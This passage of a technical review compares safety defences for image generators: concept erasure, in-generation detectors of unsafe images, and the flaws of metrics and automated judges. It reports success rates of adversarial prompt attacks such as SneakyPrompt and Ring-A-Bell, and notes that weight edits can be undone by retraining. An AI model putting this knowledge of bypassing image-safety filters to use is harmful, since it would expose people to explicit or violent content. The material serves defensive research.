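Here p_θ(x) is the probability that the model in training produces x, and p_φ(x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. A picture scores highly if training has made it more likely. A lower β lets training move the model further from the original.

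A diffusion model can't easily calculate these probabilities, because countless denoising paths lead to the same picture. Diffusion-DPO, the version for image generators, replaces them with denoising errors. According to *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026), it does this by minimising an upper bound on the original loss. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the trained model's squared errors in predicting the noise in the safe and unsafe pictures, and F⁺ and F⁻ the frozen copy's errors. Leaving out constants, the loss is

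−log σ(−β[(E⁺ − F⁺) − (E⁻ − F⁻)])

This loss falls if the model gets better at denoising the safe picture or worse at denoising the unsafe one.

### Two apparent sign errors in the printed loss

The last bracket of the loss printed in the DUO paper is (E⁻ + F⁻), but the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint for a minus sign. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes the Diffusion-DPO score as a log-likelihood ratio between the trained model and the frozen one. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the loss must subtract F⁻ from E⁻, just as it subtracts F⁺ from E⁺. Park and colleagues also use a minus sign when they explain the formula.

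The plus sign would almost stop the training. It wouldn't reverse it, because F⁻ comes from the frozen model and stays fixed. At the start the two models are identical, so the correct formula gives σ(0) = 0.5 and leaves plenty of room for improvement. But if E⁻ and F⁻ are both 0.1 and β is 500, the plus sign makes the number inside σ 500 × 0.2 = 100. The loss is then almost zero before training begins, and the model has practically nothing to learn from. DUO clearly changed the model, so the code presumably has the minus sign.

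Another sign looks wrong in the term that preserves the model's other abilities. Park and colleagues found that β alone didn't protect these well enough, so they added

L_prior = ‖ε_φ(x_T) − ε_θ(x_T)‖²

where x_T is pure noise, and ε_φ and ε_θ are the predictions of the frozen and trained models. The term penalises the trained model for departing from the original at full noise. At that point the latent contains no picture, so the term shouldn't protect any unsafe features. The printed formula for the total loss places it inside a bracket with a minus sign in front, which would reward departures from the original instead.

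In the experiments, the model's pictures for ordinary captions became unrecognisable at a low β without the term. Adding the term at the same β kept them plausible and weakened the defence only slightly.

*Diffusion-SDPO* points to a weakness in the preference loss that may explain why DUO needed this extra protection. The loss depends only on the gap between the model's errors on the safe and unsafe pictures. If the error on the safe picture rises by 0.01 and the error on the unsafe picture rises by 0.05, the loss still falls, although the model has become worse at drawing both. SafeGen has less of this problem because it gives the network a definite target for every picture.

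Park and colleagues tried five values of β from 100 to 2,000. They recommend 500 against attackers who can only submit prompts. Against attackers who have the model's weights, they recommend 250, which lets the model move further from the original.

### Why violence needed four concepts

Park and colleagues needed more than one adapter to remove violence. They split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, made 64 pairs for each, trained an adapter on each set, and merged the four. They explain that violence has many subcategories, and they found training on it less stable than training on nudity.

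This may be because DUO learns from the difference between the two pictures in each pair. For nudity, that difference is nearly always bare skin versus clothing, but for violence it varies from pair to pair, so the differences don't average into one visual change that the model could learn to avoid.

The split also brings back part of the problem that DUO was meant to solve, because its developers must now list the forms that violence takes instead of listing forbidden words. The prompts behind three of the four sets describe a man. A picture of an exploding building may share few features with the images in any of the sets, so the defence would have to generalise to stop it.

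### Generators without an image-only layer

SafeGen relies on Stable Diffusion 1.4 keeping self-attention separate from cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 instead use a multimodal diffusion transformer, which turns the words of the prompt and small patches of the picture into tokens, puts them in one sequence, and lets every token draw on every other in the same attention layer.

*SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues) distinguishes two kinds of block in FLUX.1. Some blocks have separate query, key and value matrices for text tokens and image tokens, while others use one set for both. The nearest equivalent of SafeGen's edit would be to retrain only the image tokens' matrices in the blocks that keep them separate. However, this would alter how the generator follows the prompt as well as how it draws, because attention in these blocks also compares image tokens' queries with text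 tokens' keys.

According to *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), text dominates attention only briefly in these generators before attention among image tokens takes over. An image-based defence could target that later activity, although the prompt may have fixed much of the content by then. When a user supplies a picture to edit, that picture also keeps influencing the result for much of the process, so a defence for image editing would have to deal with features that come from the user's picture.

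DUO provides the most direct evidence that an image-based edit can carry over to a newer model design. Park and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 3 and report that it removed nudity there too. Image quality did not fall: the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones (lower is better), was 21.26 at β = 500, against 21.83 for the original model. But the paper doesn't say which layers the adapter changed, and this model has no separate cross-attention layers that the edit could leave unchanged. The result therefore shows that training on matched pictures can work with the newer design, but not that the edit avoided the layers that handle text.

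SafeRoPE was designed for FLUX.1, and it depends on text. Yang and colleagues combined unsafe subjects with modifiers and sentence templates to create a set of prompts called Unsafe-1K. They ran these through the generator and collected the queries and keys of the subject words in each attention head, one of the more than 1,000 parallel units that carry out attention in such models. For each head they calculated the main directions of these vectors. Any new query or key q then gets a risk score:

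risk = ‖Pq‖² / ‖q‖²

where Pq is the part of q that lies along the unsafe directions. A score of 0 means that q has no such part, and a score of 1 means that q lies entirely along those directions. SafeRoPE rotates the unsafe part by an amount that grows with the score and leaves the rest alone. It acts only in heads that clearly separate unsafe prompts from safe ones, because changing every head damaged the pictures.

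On FLUX.1-dev, SafeRoPE reduced the share of unsafe images from 38.8% to 15.4% on Unsafe-1K, but only from 10.3% to 7.0% on sexual prompts from I2P. The larger fall is weak evidence of how SafeRoPE handles unseen prompts, because Yang and colleagues also used Unsafe-1K to find the unsafe directions and train the rotations. Without retraining, the same rotations reduced the unsafe share on I2P from 6.9% to 5.1% on FLUX.1-schnell, a closely related generator. Rotations trained on FLUX.1-schnell itself reduced it to 4.2%.

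*Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts attention during generation. The method first trains a simple classifier on labelled text-image pairs to recognise attention patterns that go with unsafe pictures. At each denoising step, it makes five small adjustments to the attention pattern, which lower the unsafe score while keeping the pattern close to both the original and a safe reference. The generator then repeats the step with the adjusted pattern.

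This method depends partly on the text, even though it doesn't search the prompt for forbidden words. The patterns it adjusts include links between words and regions of the picture, as well as links between regions. An unfamiliar prompt could produce an unsafe picture through links that the classifier hasn't learned to recognise.

Azam and colleagues intervene during generation because users can undo a weight edit by adding a small adapter. They tested their method on a copy of FLUX.1-dev with an adapter trained to produce unsafe images. SafeGen and DUO can't be disabled by deleting a filter, but anyone who has the weights can undo them by training the model again. A method that runs during generation works against such an adapter only while the operator controls the code, since a user who runs the model privately can switch the method off.

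### Generators that predict one token at a time

Autoregressive generators work more like language models. They build a picture from a fixed set of visual tokens, called a codebook, and choose each token based on the prompt and the tokens already chosen. They don't predict noise, so SafeGen's and DUO's losses can't be applied to them unchanged.

Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, adapted the idea behind Erased Stable Diffusion to three such generators: Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro. A frozen copy of the generator first produces a harmful picture from a written description of the unwanted concept. At each position in the picture, the copy then scores every possible next token twice, once with the description (z_c) and once with no text (z_u). A second copy learns to match the probabilities given by

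z_u − η(z_c − z_u)

This is the formula of Erased Stable Diffusion with token scores in place of noise predictions, so the unwanted description makes harmful tokens less likely. Both sets of scores use the same partial picture, because comparing two separately generated pictures made training unstable and damaged the model's general ability.

Obliviate depends on text, and its results vary greatly with the wording. On Emu3-Gen, when Obliviate used a short description of explicit content, a detector still found nudity in an average of 27.8% of images across four sets of test prompts. A fuller description reduced this to 4.8%. The effect was reversed for the Coca-Cola logo, where the brand name reduced detections to 4.1% but a detailed description of the lettering and colours left them at 91.2%. A developer would have to find the right wording for each concept.

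The results are also relevant to how DUO handles violence. Obliviate removed gore much less reliably than nudity. On Janus-Pro, a classifier still flagged 77.8% of images from gory prompts, down from 94.7%. Shakibania and colleagues also merged adapters for different kinds of everyday object. With one or two merged, the erased objects no longer appeared, but with five they still appeared in 47.6% of images on average. Erasing objects from Janus-Pro is very different from erasing violence from Stable Diffusion, but the result suggests that splitting a broad harm into more and more adapters has limits. The tests included prompts designed to get round erasure, but Shakibania and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

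Two other methods for autoregressive generators work more directly on images. *VCE* (2025), like DUO, uses pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. To make the safe picture, it describes everything in the unsafe one, removes the unsafe elements from the description, and generates a new picture from what remains. Park and colleagues rejected a similar rewording approach because it often changed unrelated details, so VCE's pairs may isolate the harm less cleanly than DUO's.

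*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) edits the codebook. The generator makes pictures from a set of prompts, flags the harmful ones, and rewrites the prompts that produced them with minimal changes. The method compares the visual tokens from the harmful and rewritten prompts, finds the main directions in which they differ, and removes those directions from every entry in the codebook. It then fine-tunes the codebook in the remaining directions to restore image quality.

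Of the methods for autoregressive generators described here, the codebook edit comes closest to SafeGen's aim. Every picture uses the codebook, so the edit applies whatever the prompt. But designing the edit still depends on text, because pairs of prompts determine which directions count as harmful. The edit may also have trouble targeting only unsafe images. A codebook entry describes a small patch of a picture, and a patch of bare skin can look the same in a pornographic image and a beach photograph. An image is often explicit because of how its patches fit together, which no single entry contains.

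## Detecting unsafe images while they are being generated

A detector can stop generation partway, without editing the model's weights as SafeGen and DUO do. This also saves the computing time needed to finish the image. However, detecting unsafe content at that stage is difficult because the image is still mostly noise.

### Estimating the finished picture early

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel between picture and noise. Let z_0 be the clean latent, ε random noise, and t the share of noise, which falls from 1 to 0 during generation. Training mixes the two along a straight line:

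z_t = (1 − t)z_0 + tε

The network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − z_0, the rate at which z_t changes as t grows. Subtracting t times the velocity removes the noise:

z_t − tv = (1 − t)z_0 + tε − tε + tz_0 = z_0

At any step, z_0 is therefore approximately z_t − tv. Suppose that at one position the clean latent is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, z_t is 0.2 and v is −1.2, so z_t − tv = 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8.

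The generator has already computed v for its own next step, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. It is only approximate because many different pictures could correspond to the same noisy latent, and the network predicts an average over them, which makes early estimates look blurred. *InGuard*, which writes the same rule with time running the other way, gives an example from Z-Image-Turbo, a generator that needs only nine steps. By the third or fourth step, the estimate showed a recognisable cartoon scene, while the latent still looked noisy.

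### Four signals that a detector can use

IGD (In-Generation Detection) uses the predicted noise itself. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) passed Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise prediction at step 5 of 50 to a small five-layer classifier. If the classifier labels the prediction unsafe, generation stops. They trained the classifier on 1,400 I2P prompts from seven categories of harm and 1,400 captions of everyday photographs. The training data included no disguised prompts.

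The classifier's accuracy on plain prompts was 91.0% at step 5, fell to 80.8% at step 15, and rose to 90.3% at the last step. This is odd for a classifier that relies on the picture, because the picture gets clearer at every step. At step 5 the latent is still mostly noise, so much of the signal may come from the prompt's influence on the network's prediction.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, wanted a single detector for many generators. Generators arrange their latents differently, so a classifier trained on one model's latents can't interpret another's. FlowGuard therefore first turns the latent into a small colour picture, 128 pixels wide, with a linear formula:

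x = Wz + b

Fitting W and b for a new generator takes as few as 100 latents paired with their decoded pictures, and no safety labels. The pictures decoded this way are much rougher than the real decoder's, but producing them takes over 97% less memory. FlowGuard decodes the current noisy latent rather than the one-step estimate, so it then filters out fine detail to reduce the noise. An image classifier shared by all the generators gives the probability that the picture is unsafe, and generation stops if this reaches 0.5. The classifier's training began with nearly finished pictures and worked back to step 20 of 50.

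InGuard's latent detector works directly on the one-step estimate, without converting it into pixels. Its developers first trained a network to extract the same features from latents that an ordinary image classifier extracts from the corresponding photographs. They then trained it on up to 50,000 labelled latents, separately for each generator. The detector decides once, after 44–50% of the steps, and stops generation if it finds pornography, gore or one of five protected characters. An image classifier run on the finished pictures scored only 0.3 to 1.7 points higher on F1, a measure that combines missed images and false alarms.

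CSTI, the detector introduced earlier for its low false-alarm rate, uses the two predictions of classifier-free guidance. It takes the internal activations behind each one at a single layer and subtracts one set from the other:

D_t = H_t(with prompt) − H_t(without prompt)

The method records the average and root mean square of each channel of D_t at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. The root mean square measures the size of the difference regardless of its sign. After step 15, a linear classifier combines these values into one risk score. Stopping at step 15 cut generation time by 61–72%.

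To set the threshold, Li and colleagues scored 200 harmless prompts. CSTI stops a new request only if

(1 + number of harmless prompts scoring at least as high) / 201 ≤ 0.075

which means that no more than 14 of the 200 scored as high. If new harmless requests come from the same distribution as those 200, this rule keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below 7.5%. Unlike most claims of guaranteed safety, this one has a proof behind it, but it limits only false alarms and puts no limit on missed images.

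### Repairing the picture instead of stopping it

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the unsafe part of a picture and lets generation continue. It acts late because recognisable structure typically appears after 70–80% of the denoising. At chosen steps, the program decodes the latent, and an image classifier called the auditor checks for nudity and violence and maps their location. The program masks roughly the highest-scoring 15% of the picture, and a second model, built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, generates five replacements for the masked area. The auditor scores each one, and the program puts the best back into the latent if it is safer than the original, still fits the prompt and blends in.

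If none of the five qualifies, the original picture continues unchanged. This protects image quality but lets an unsafe picture through after the auditor has flagged it. The auditor also misses some unsafe pictures. It recognised 78% of held-out images with nudity and 89% of those with violence. GuardPaint is only partly prompt-independent, because it uses the image alone to decide whether to intervene but uses the prompt to make and score the repair.

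Dhoot and colleagues tested GuardPaint on five attack families: SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion, PGJ, DACA and Ring-A-Bell. All five supply prompts that an automated search or a language model has altered to get past filters. They report that fewer attacks succeeded for every combination of attack and generator, but the size of the fall varied widely:

| Generator | Attack family | Success without GuardPaint | Success with GuardPaint |
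|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% |
| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% |

In these examples, more than nine in ten attacks failed even without GuardPaint, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. The figures without GuardPaint come from a published benchmark rather than a new run, so differences in set-up could explain some of the smaller changes. Repair is also slow, taking 7–8 seconds per inspected step on the older generators and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev.

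### Do disguised prompts look alike inside the generator?

Part of the evidence for detection during generation comes from two plots in the IGD paper. Yang and colleagues took plain sexual prompts from I2P and versions disguised with Ring-A-Bell, and recorded Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoding and predicted noise for each. They plotted the encodings and the noise separately using t-SNE, a method that shows complicated data in two dimensions and tends to keep close neighbours together. The plain and disguised prompts formed separate groups in the text encodings but overlapped in the predicted noise. They conclude that a classifier trained on the noise from plain prompts can also catch disguised ones.

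The separate groups are reasonable evidence that the disguise changed the text encodings. The overlap is weaker evidence that the disguise left the predicted noise unchanged, because each noise prediction contains 16,384 numbers, and differences between predictions can disappear when t-SNE reduces each one to two numbers. Distances between groups on a t-SNE plot also mean little.

The plots also don't show that a text classifier would fail, because two groups of encodings can lie far apart and still both fall on the unsafe side of a classifier's boundary. The paper's results suggest that this happened with Ring-A-Bell, the attack that the plots illustrate. GuardT2I, a text-dependent defence, translates a prompt's encoding back into ordinary language and checks the result. When each detector was set to catch 95% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, IGD and GuardT2I both wrongly flagged 6.1% of harmless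 captions, so the defence based on text encodings did as well as the one based on predicted noise. IGD did better over all five attack methods, with an average of 7.4% false alarms against 12.0% for GuardT2I.

### Attack types absent from training

IGD's false-alarm rate stayed between 6.1% and 8.3% across those five methods, none of which was used to train it. The rate was higher, at 19.4%, on plain prompts from the seven I2P categories. It seems to depend heavily on which prompts are sampled. For plain sexual prompts, it was 26% in a test of 100 prompts and 6% in a test of 200.

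Li and colleagues later tested IGD against CSTI on more generators. They fitted CSTI without any attack prompts and set every detector's threshold so that it wrongly stopped 5% of 300 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of attack prompts that each detector stopped, for two families of sexual prompts:

| Generator | MMA-Diffusion: IGD | MMA-Diffusion: CSTI | Ring-A-Bell: IGD | Ring-A-Bell: CSTI |
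|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93.8% | 95.6% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 87.9% | 90.3% | 91.6% | 100% |
| SDXL | 72.6% | 92.2% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 59.3% | 78.4% | 89.5% | 98.6% |
| Z-Image | 36.9% | 92.9% | 77.3% | 99.0% |

CSTI holds up much better on the newer generators. But these figures count prompts, and a prompt from an attack collection doesn't always produce an unsafe picture. The attackers had tuned both families against early versions of Stable Diffusion. When *InGuard* ran MMA-Diffusion prompts through Z-Image-Turbo, a faster relative of Z-Image, only 11% of the pictures were pornographic. If Z-Image behaves similarly, most of the requests CSTI stopped there would not have produced pornography.

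Li and colleagues count those stops as successes because they want CSTI to intercept risky requests whether or not the attack works. An operator may want that too. So the 92.9% measures how well CSTI recognises a kind of request, and is much weaker evidence of how well it recognises an unsafe image. IGD may also have done better than its 36.9% suggests, since some of the requests it let through were probably harmless in practice.

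### Generators absent from training

FlowGuard provides the clearest test on new generators. Yang and colleagues trained its classifier on pictures from five generators and then tried it, unchanged, on four others. Only the linear decoder had to be fitted again. They report precision, the share of stopped images that were really unsafe, but the false-alarm rate follows from their figures for accuracy, precision and recall:

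| New generator | Unsafe images caught | Harmless images wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 87.1% | 27.6% |
| Z-Image | 84.8% | 7.5% |
| SDXL | 66.0% | 15.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 65.0% | 8.1% |

On the five familiar generators, FlowGuard caught 88–94% of unsafe images and wrongly stopped 8–21% of harmless ones. It transferred well to two of the four new generators but missed about a third of the unsafe images on the other two. All these figures come from step 20 of 50, and accuracy generally improved at later steps.

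When the classifier works from a rough picture, some of what it learned on one generator therefore transfers to another. InGuard and CSTI avoid the problem by training a new detector for each generator, which takes more work and leaves a new model unprotected until someone has collected labelled examples for it.

### InGuard's detector apart from the rest of the system

InGuard's safety rate of 97.9–98.8% describes the whole system, including its prompt classifier and its encoding edit. The rate also includes requests that never needed a defence, since 44–57% of the pictures were safe with no guardrail at all. The latent detector's own results are lower. The table compares them with those of the prompt classifier on three of the five generators:

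| Generator | Unsafe cases: prompt classifier | Unsafe cases: latent detector | False alarms: prompt classifier | False alarms: latent detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 98.8% | 95.6% | 39.3% | 9.4% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 97.7% | 91.2% | 46.8% | 6.7% |
| InternVL-U | 95.1% | 90.9% | 37.8% | 7.8% |

The prompt classifier found more of the unsafe cases than the latent detector did, the opposite of what the argument for ignoring prompts implies. But it also flagged more than a third of the requests that led to safe pictures, although InGuard sends many of those for editing instead of refusing them. The latent detector therefore helps here mainly by raising far fewer false alarms.

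The comparison favours the prompt classifier because the test prompts are undisguised descriptions of real images. The false-alarm rates may also cover somewhat different sets of requests. *InGuard* reports that the whole system blocked or altered 2.6–4.5% of harmless requests, less than the latent detector's own rate. This is probably because the system's figure excludes risky prompts that happened to produce safe pictures, which are hard cases for a detector.

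### Independence from the training prompts

None of these four signals requires the detector to read the prompt. But each detector learned from images generated from a particular set of prompts, which can limit what it detects as much as a list of words would.

Of these detectors, IGD is most at risk of having learned to tell its data sources apart instead of detecting unsafe images. Its unsafe examples came from I2P and its safe ones from photograph captions, and the tests used the same two sources. Many I2P prompts don't produce an unsafe picture, and what people ask an image generator for also differs from everyday photographs in subject and style. A classifier could score well by learning those differences. IGD was most accurate on hate, at 95.7%, even though hateful images have no common look. This is only weak evidence that it learned the sources, because there were just 47 hate prompts.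 IGD's false-alarm rate of about 16% in the earlier test on near-harmful prompts also fits this explanation.

CSTI depends on the prompt because it subtracts the network's activity without the prompt, keeping only what the prompt adds. If a user uploads an unsafe picture for editing and leaves the prompt blank, the two runs of the network are identical, so D_t is zero and CSTI has nothing to detect. FlowGuard and InGuard's latent detector would still have a picture to check. CSTI also needs predictions both with and without the prompt, so a model that runs without guidance would have to make an extra prediction at each inspected step.

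InGuard's training and test prompts came from the same procedure, RevGen, though no source image contributed prompts to both sets. The latent detector's 91–96% therefore reflects performance on new pictures from a familiar prompt family. FlowGuard's design is better in one respect. Yang and colleagues drew about 4,000 prompts from a single toxicity category and labelled each example by its finished picture, so a prompt's source reveals less about the label. Even so, a new prompt family could produce unsafe pictures unlike any from those prompts.

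Testing a detector on safe and unsafe pictures generated from the same prompt could show how much it relies on the prompt. A prompt often produces both, depending on the random start, as the sexual prompts did on FLUX.1 Dev. A detector that relies on the picture should stop only the unsafe ones, while one that has learned to recognise the prompt will tend to treat both alike. The second detector could still score very well on a collection of attack prompts.

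## How an image is counted as unsafe, and what the defence costs

All the rates quoted so far depend on a judge, usually an automatic classifier, that labels which images are unsafe. Papers use different judges and calculate scores from the labels in different ways, so the same images can support quite different claims.

### Turning detections into a score

SafeGen's main score is the nudity removal rate. Li and colleagues ran the same prompts through the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and through the defended model, and used NudeNet to count the exposed body parts in both sets of images:

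nudity removal rate = (P₀ − P₁) / P₀

P₀ is the number of parts in the original model's images and P₁ the number in the defended model's. On captions that a program wrote for pornographic pictures, the count fell from 4,533 to 27, so the rate is (4,533 − 27) / 4,533 = 99.4%.

This rate counts exposed parts rather than images. Suppose 100 images each show five exposed parts, and a defence covers four in each. The rate is 80%, yet all 100 images still show nudity. A defence that covered every part in 80 of the images and none in the other 20 would also score 80%.

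The removal rate also depends on how much nudity the undefended model produces. Li and colleagues ran NudeNet on 1,500 images of people made from harmless prompts. It detected 20 exposed body parts in the original model's images, and they attribute these detections to errors. For five versions of SafeGen, the count ranged from 14 to 28. As removal rates, these counts would range from 30% to −40%, although there was no real nudity to remove. Such errors may also account for some of the 27 parts left in the main test.

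*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but counts unsafe images instead of body parts. The rate still depends on the undefended model, but covering four body parts out of five no longer improves a defence's score.

Park and colleagues report a defence success rate for DUO:

defence success rate = images judged safe / all images

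This formula leaves out the undefended model's result, which readers need to interpret a defence's success rate. With no defence, FLUX.1 Dev produced unsafe images only 16.5% of the time on sexual prompts from I2P, so it would score 83.5%. A defence that lowered the unsafe share to 5% would score 95%, but it would have removed only about 70% of the unsafe images.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP can encode pictures as well as text, and the score compares the direction of the prompt's encoding t with that of the image's encoding v:

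CLIP score = 100 × (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

On ordinary prompts, a high score is good. On unsafe prompts, Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of safety because the image departs from what the user wanted. On the captions of pornographic pictures, SafeGen lowered the score from 26.61 to 17.16, while the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion lowered it only to 22.71. But the score is a poor measure of safety because an image can be safe and still match much of the prompt. A defence that clothes the person and keeps the room and the lighting is rated worse than one that ruins the whole picture, even if both pictures are safe.

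### Which body parts count

NudeNet gives each detected body part a label and a confidence value, and researchers decide which labels to count. For DUO, Park and colleagues count four: exposed female breasts, female genitals, male genitals and the anus. For SafeGen, Li and colleagues leave out feet and armpits, which they say most people don't find explicit, but count bellies, buttocks and male chests. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for steering newer generators, counts nine labels, including feet and armpits. A barefoot man in swimming trunks therefore has no exposed parts that count under DUO, up to two under SafeGen, and more under SHIFT.

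Researchers also choose how confident a detection must be before it counts. *SHIFT* and *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold at 0.6. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.7 to reduce false detections. A lower threshold includes more doubtful detections from both the original and the defended model, so it can raise or lower the removal rate.

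NudeNet can't detect violence or hate, so many papers use Q16 for these. Q16 is a classifier built on CLIP that detects inappropriate images in general. Stable Diffusion's safety checker also uses CLIP. According to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), the checker flags any image whose encoding is close to one of 17 preset concepts.

*SHIFT* and Meng et al. both count an image as unsafe if either of two judges, Q16 or NudeNet, flags it. This misses fewer unsafe images than using one judge, but it includes the false alarms of both. Under *SHIFT*'s nine labels, a bare foot alone makes an image "inappropriate".

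Meng and colleagues had this problem when they tested SafePatch, their add-on module for Stable Diffusion 1.4, on prompts from the automated search SneakyPrompt. The combined judge flagged 9% of the images as unsafe, but a manual check found no unsafe images. The same judge flagged 57% of SafeGen's images, slightly more than the undefended model's 55%. Li and colleagues had reported removal rates of about 98% for SafeGen on prompts from the same kind of search. The two teams may have used different prompts, and Q16 may have flagged SafeGen's distorted pictures for something other than nudity. Meng and colleagues report a manual check only for SafePatch, so the 57% could be largely false alarms.

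The choice of judge can also change which defence comes out ahead. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, compared defences on sexual prompts from I2P with two judges, NudeNet and ImageGuard, which is based on a multimodal language model. Three of the rows, all for Stable Diffusion 1.4, show the problem:

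| Model | Unsafe images according to ImageGuard | Unsafe images according to NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51.00% | 29.67% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 8.00% | 3.00% |
| RECE, another text-dependent edit | 6.33% | 4.67% |

RECE did better than Erased Stable Diffusion according to ImageGuard, but worse according to NudeNet. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 images. If so, the two defences differed by only five images on each measure.

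### How well the judges agree with people

Kim and colleagues prefer ImageGuard because older detectors often misjudge generated images. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), a collection of 10,000 images labelled by people, the generated images differ from the real photographs in content and tend to be noisier and more complex. A detector that works well on photographs may therefore do worse on generated images.

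A newer way to detect unsafe images is to use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture. Chen and colleagues asked one whether each image showed a given thing, such as "blood", and counted the image as unsafe if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.5. To choose a detection method, they generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had three experts label each one for nudity, violence and horror. The vision-language model found 94.8% of the images that the experts labelled as horror, while MHSC, a classifier trained on labelled examples, found 16.0%.

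Overall accuracy is a weak guide to how well a detector works when most images are safe. NudeNet agreed with the experts about nudity for 81.8% of the images, but by the paper's count only 16.0% of the images showed nudity, so a detector that always answered "no" would have been right for about 84%.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three automated tools with two people who labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The two people agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker matched their verdict on 59.0% of the images, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. The classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, an earlier study, matched it on 73.5%, and Moderation API on 89.2%. The safety checker may have done badly partly because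 it looks for sexual content, while "unsafe" can mean much more.

A vision-language model's verdict also depends on the question it is given. To measure violence, Park and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether an image might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". The question doesn't mention violence, so a nude or a frightening but bloodless picture could count as a failure.

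*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used the same procedure for violence, then scored the images again with Q16. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.943 across models and settings, so they tend to rank settings in the same order, but this doesn't show that they flag the same images or that either agrees with people. The paper also replaced NudeNet with a second nudity classifier, because its method used NudeNet during generation as well as for scoring. The two classifiers' results differed in places, but the method still scored better than its competitors. A similar concern applies to SafePatch, because Meng and colleagues used NudeNet both to screen its training pictures and to score the result.

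Kim and colleagues also compared people's judgements with GPT-5.2's. Both were shown the results of four defences and asked which picture best removed the nudity while keeping the rest. Both chose Kim and colleagues' own method most often, people 49.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 74.0% of the time, so the method's lead looked much larger when the model was the judge.

### SafeGen's user study

Li and colleagues also asked people directly. They recruited 82 adults, 53 men and 29 women aged 21 to 47. In one part of the study, participants looked at 100 images for each of three defences, all made from adversarial prompts, and reported how many were sexually explicit:

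| Defence | Images that participants still found explicit |
|---|---|
| SafeGen | 0.07% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 22.35% |
| Mosaic laid over detected nudity | 45.83% |

(The 23.8% quoted earlier for the safety checker comes from the paper's introduction.) The mosaic overlay uses the same tool that made SafeGen's training pictures, but applies it to the finished image. Participants disagreed widely about whether the mosaic hid enough or left the picture explicit.

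SafeGen's images can also look blurred or covered in mosaic, but almost nobody called them explicit, probably because SafeGen disrupts much more of the picture. Participants rated how well the images matched adversarial prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, and SafeGen averaged 0.16. That is below the scale's minimum, so Li and colleagues may have converted the ratings, but the pictures clearly bore almost no relation to the prompts.

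The 0.07% corresponds to about six "explicit" verdicts out of 8,200. All 82 participants judged the same 100 images, so adding participants doesn't make the result more precise for new prompts. Even if none of 100 randomly chosen prompts produced an explicit image, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The questions also named the defence being judged, which may have influenced the answers.

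Another part of the study covered more defences, with 30 images for each. Participants rated a considerable share of the images as explicit for Erased Stable Diffusion and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, although both generally had higher removal rates than the safety checker. These two defences often put clothes on the person, which lowers NudeNet's count, but the pose or the sexual act can remain, and NudeNet has no label for either. The removal rate therefore overstates how much explicit content such defences remove.

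To measure false alarms, participants looked through 1,500 images made from harmless prompts for each defence and counted those the defence had wrongly obscured or blocked. SafeGen's false alarm rate stayed below 1.4% for all five selections of training pictures. The safety checker also had very few false alarms, while the mosaic overlay covered many harmless images. Participants gave a single total for each set of 1,500 images, so they may well have missed some mistakes.

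### Image quality on ordinary captions

To check whether a defence damages harmless pictures, researchers usually generate images from the captions of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and calculate three scores. One is the CLIP score. Another is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the generated images as a group with real photographs:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

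An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features. μ and Σ are the averages and covariances of these features in the real pictures (r) and the generated ones (g), and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low FID means the two groups look statistically alike, but it doesn't show whether any particular picture is good.

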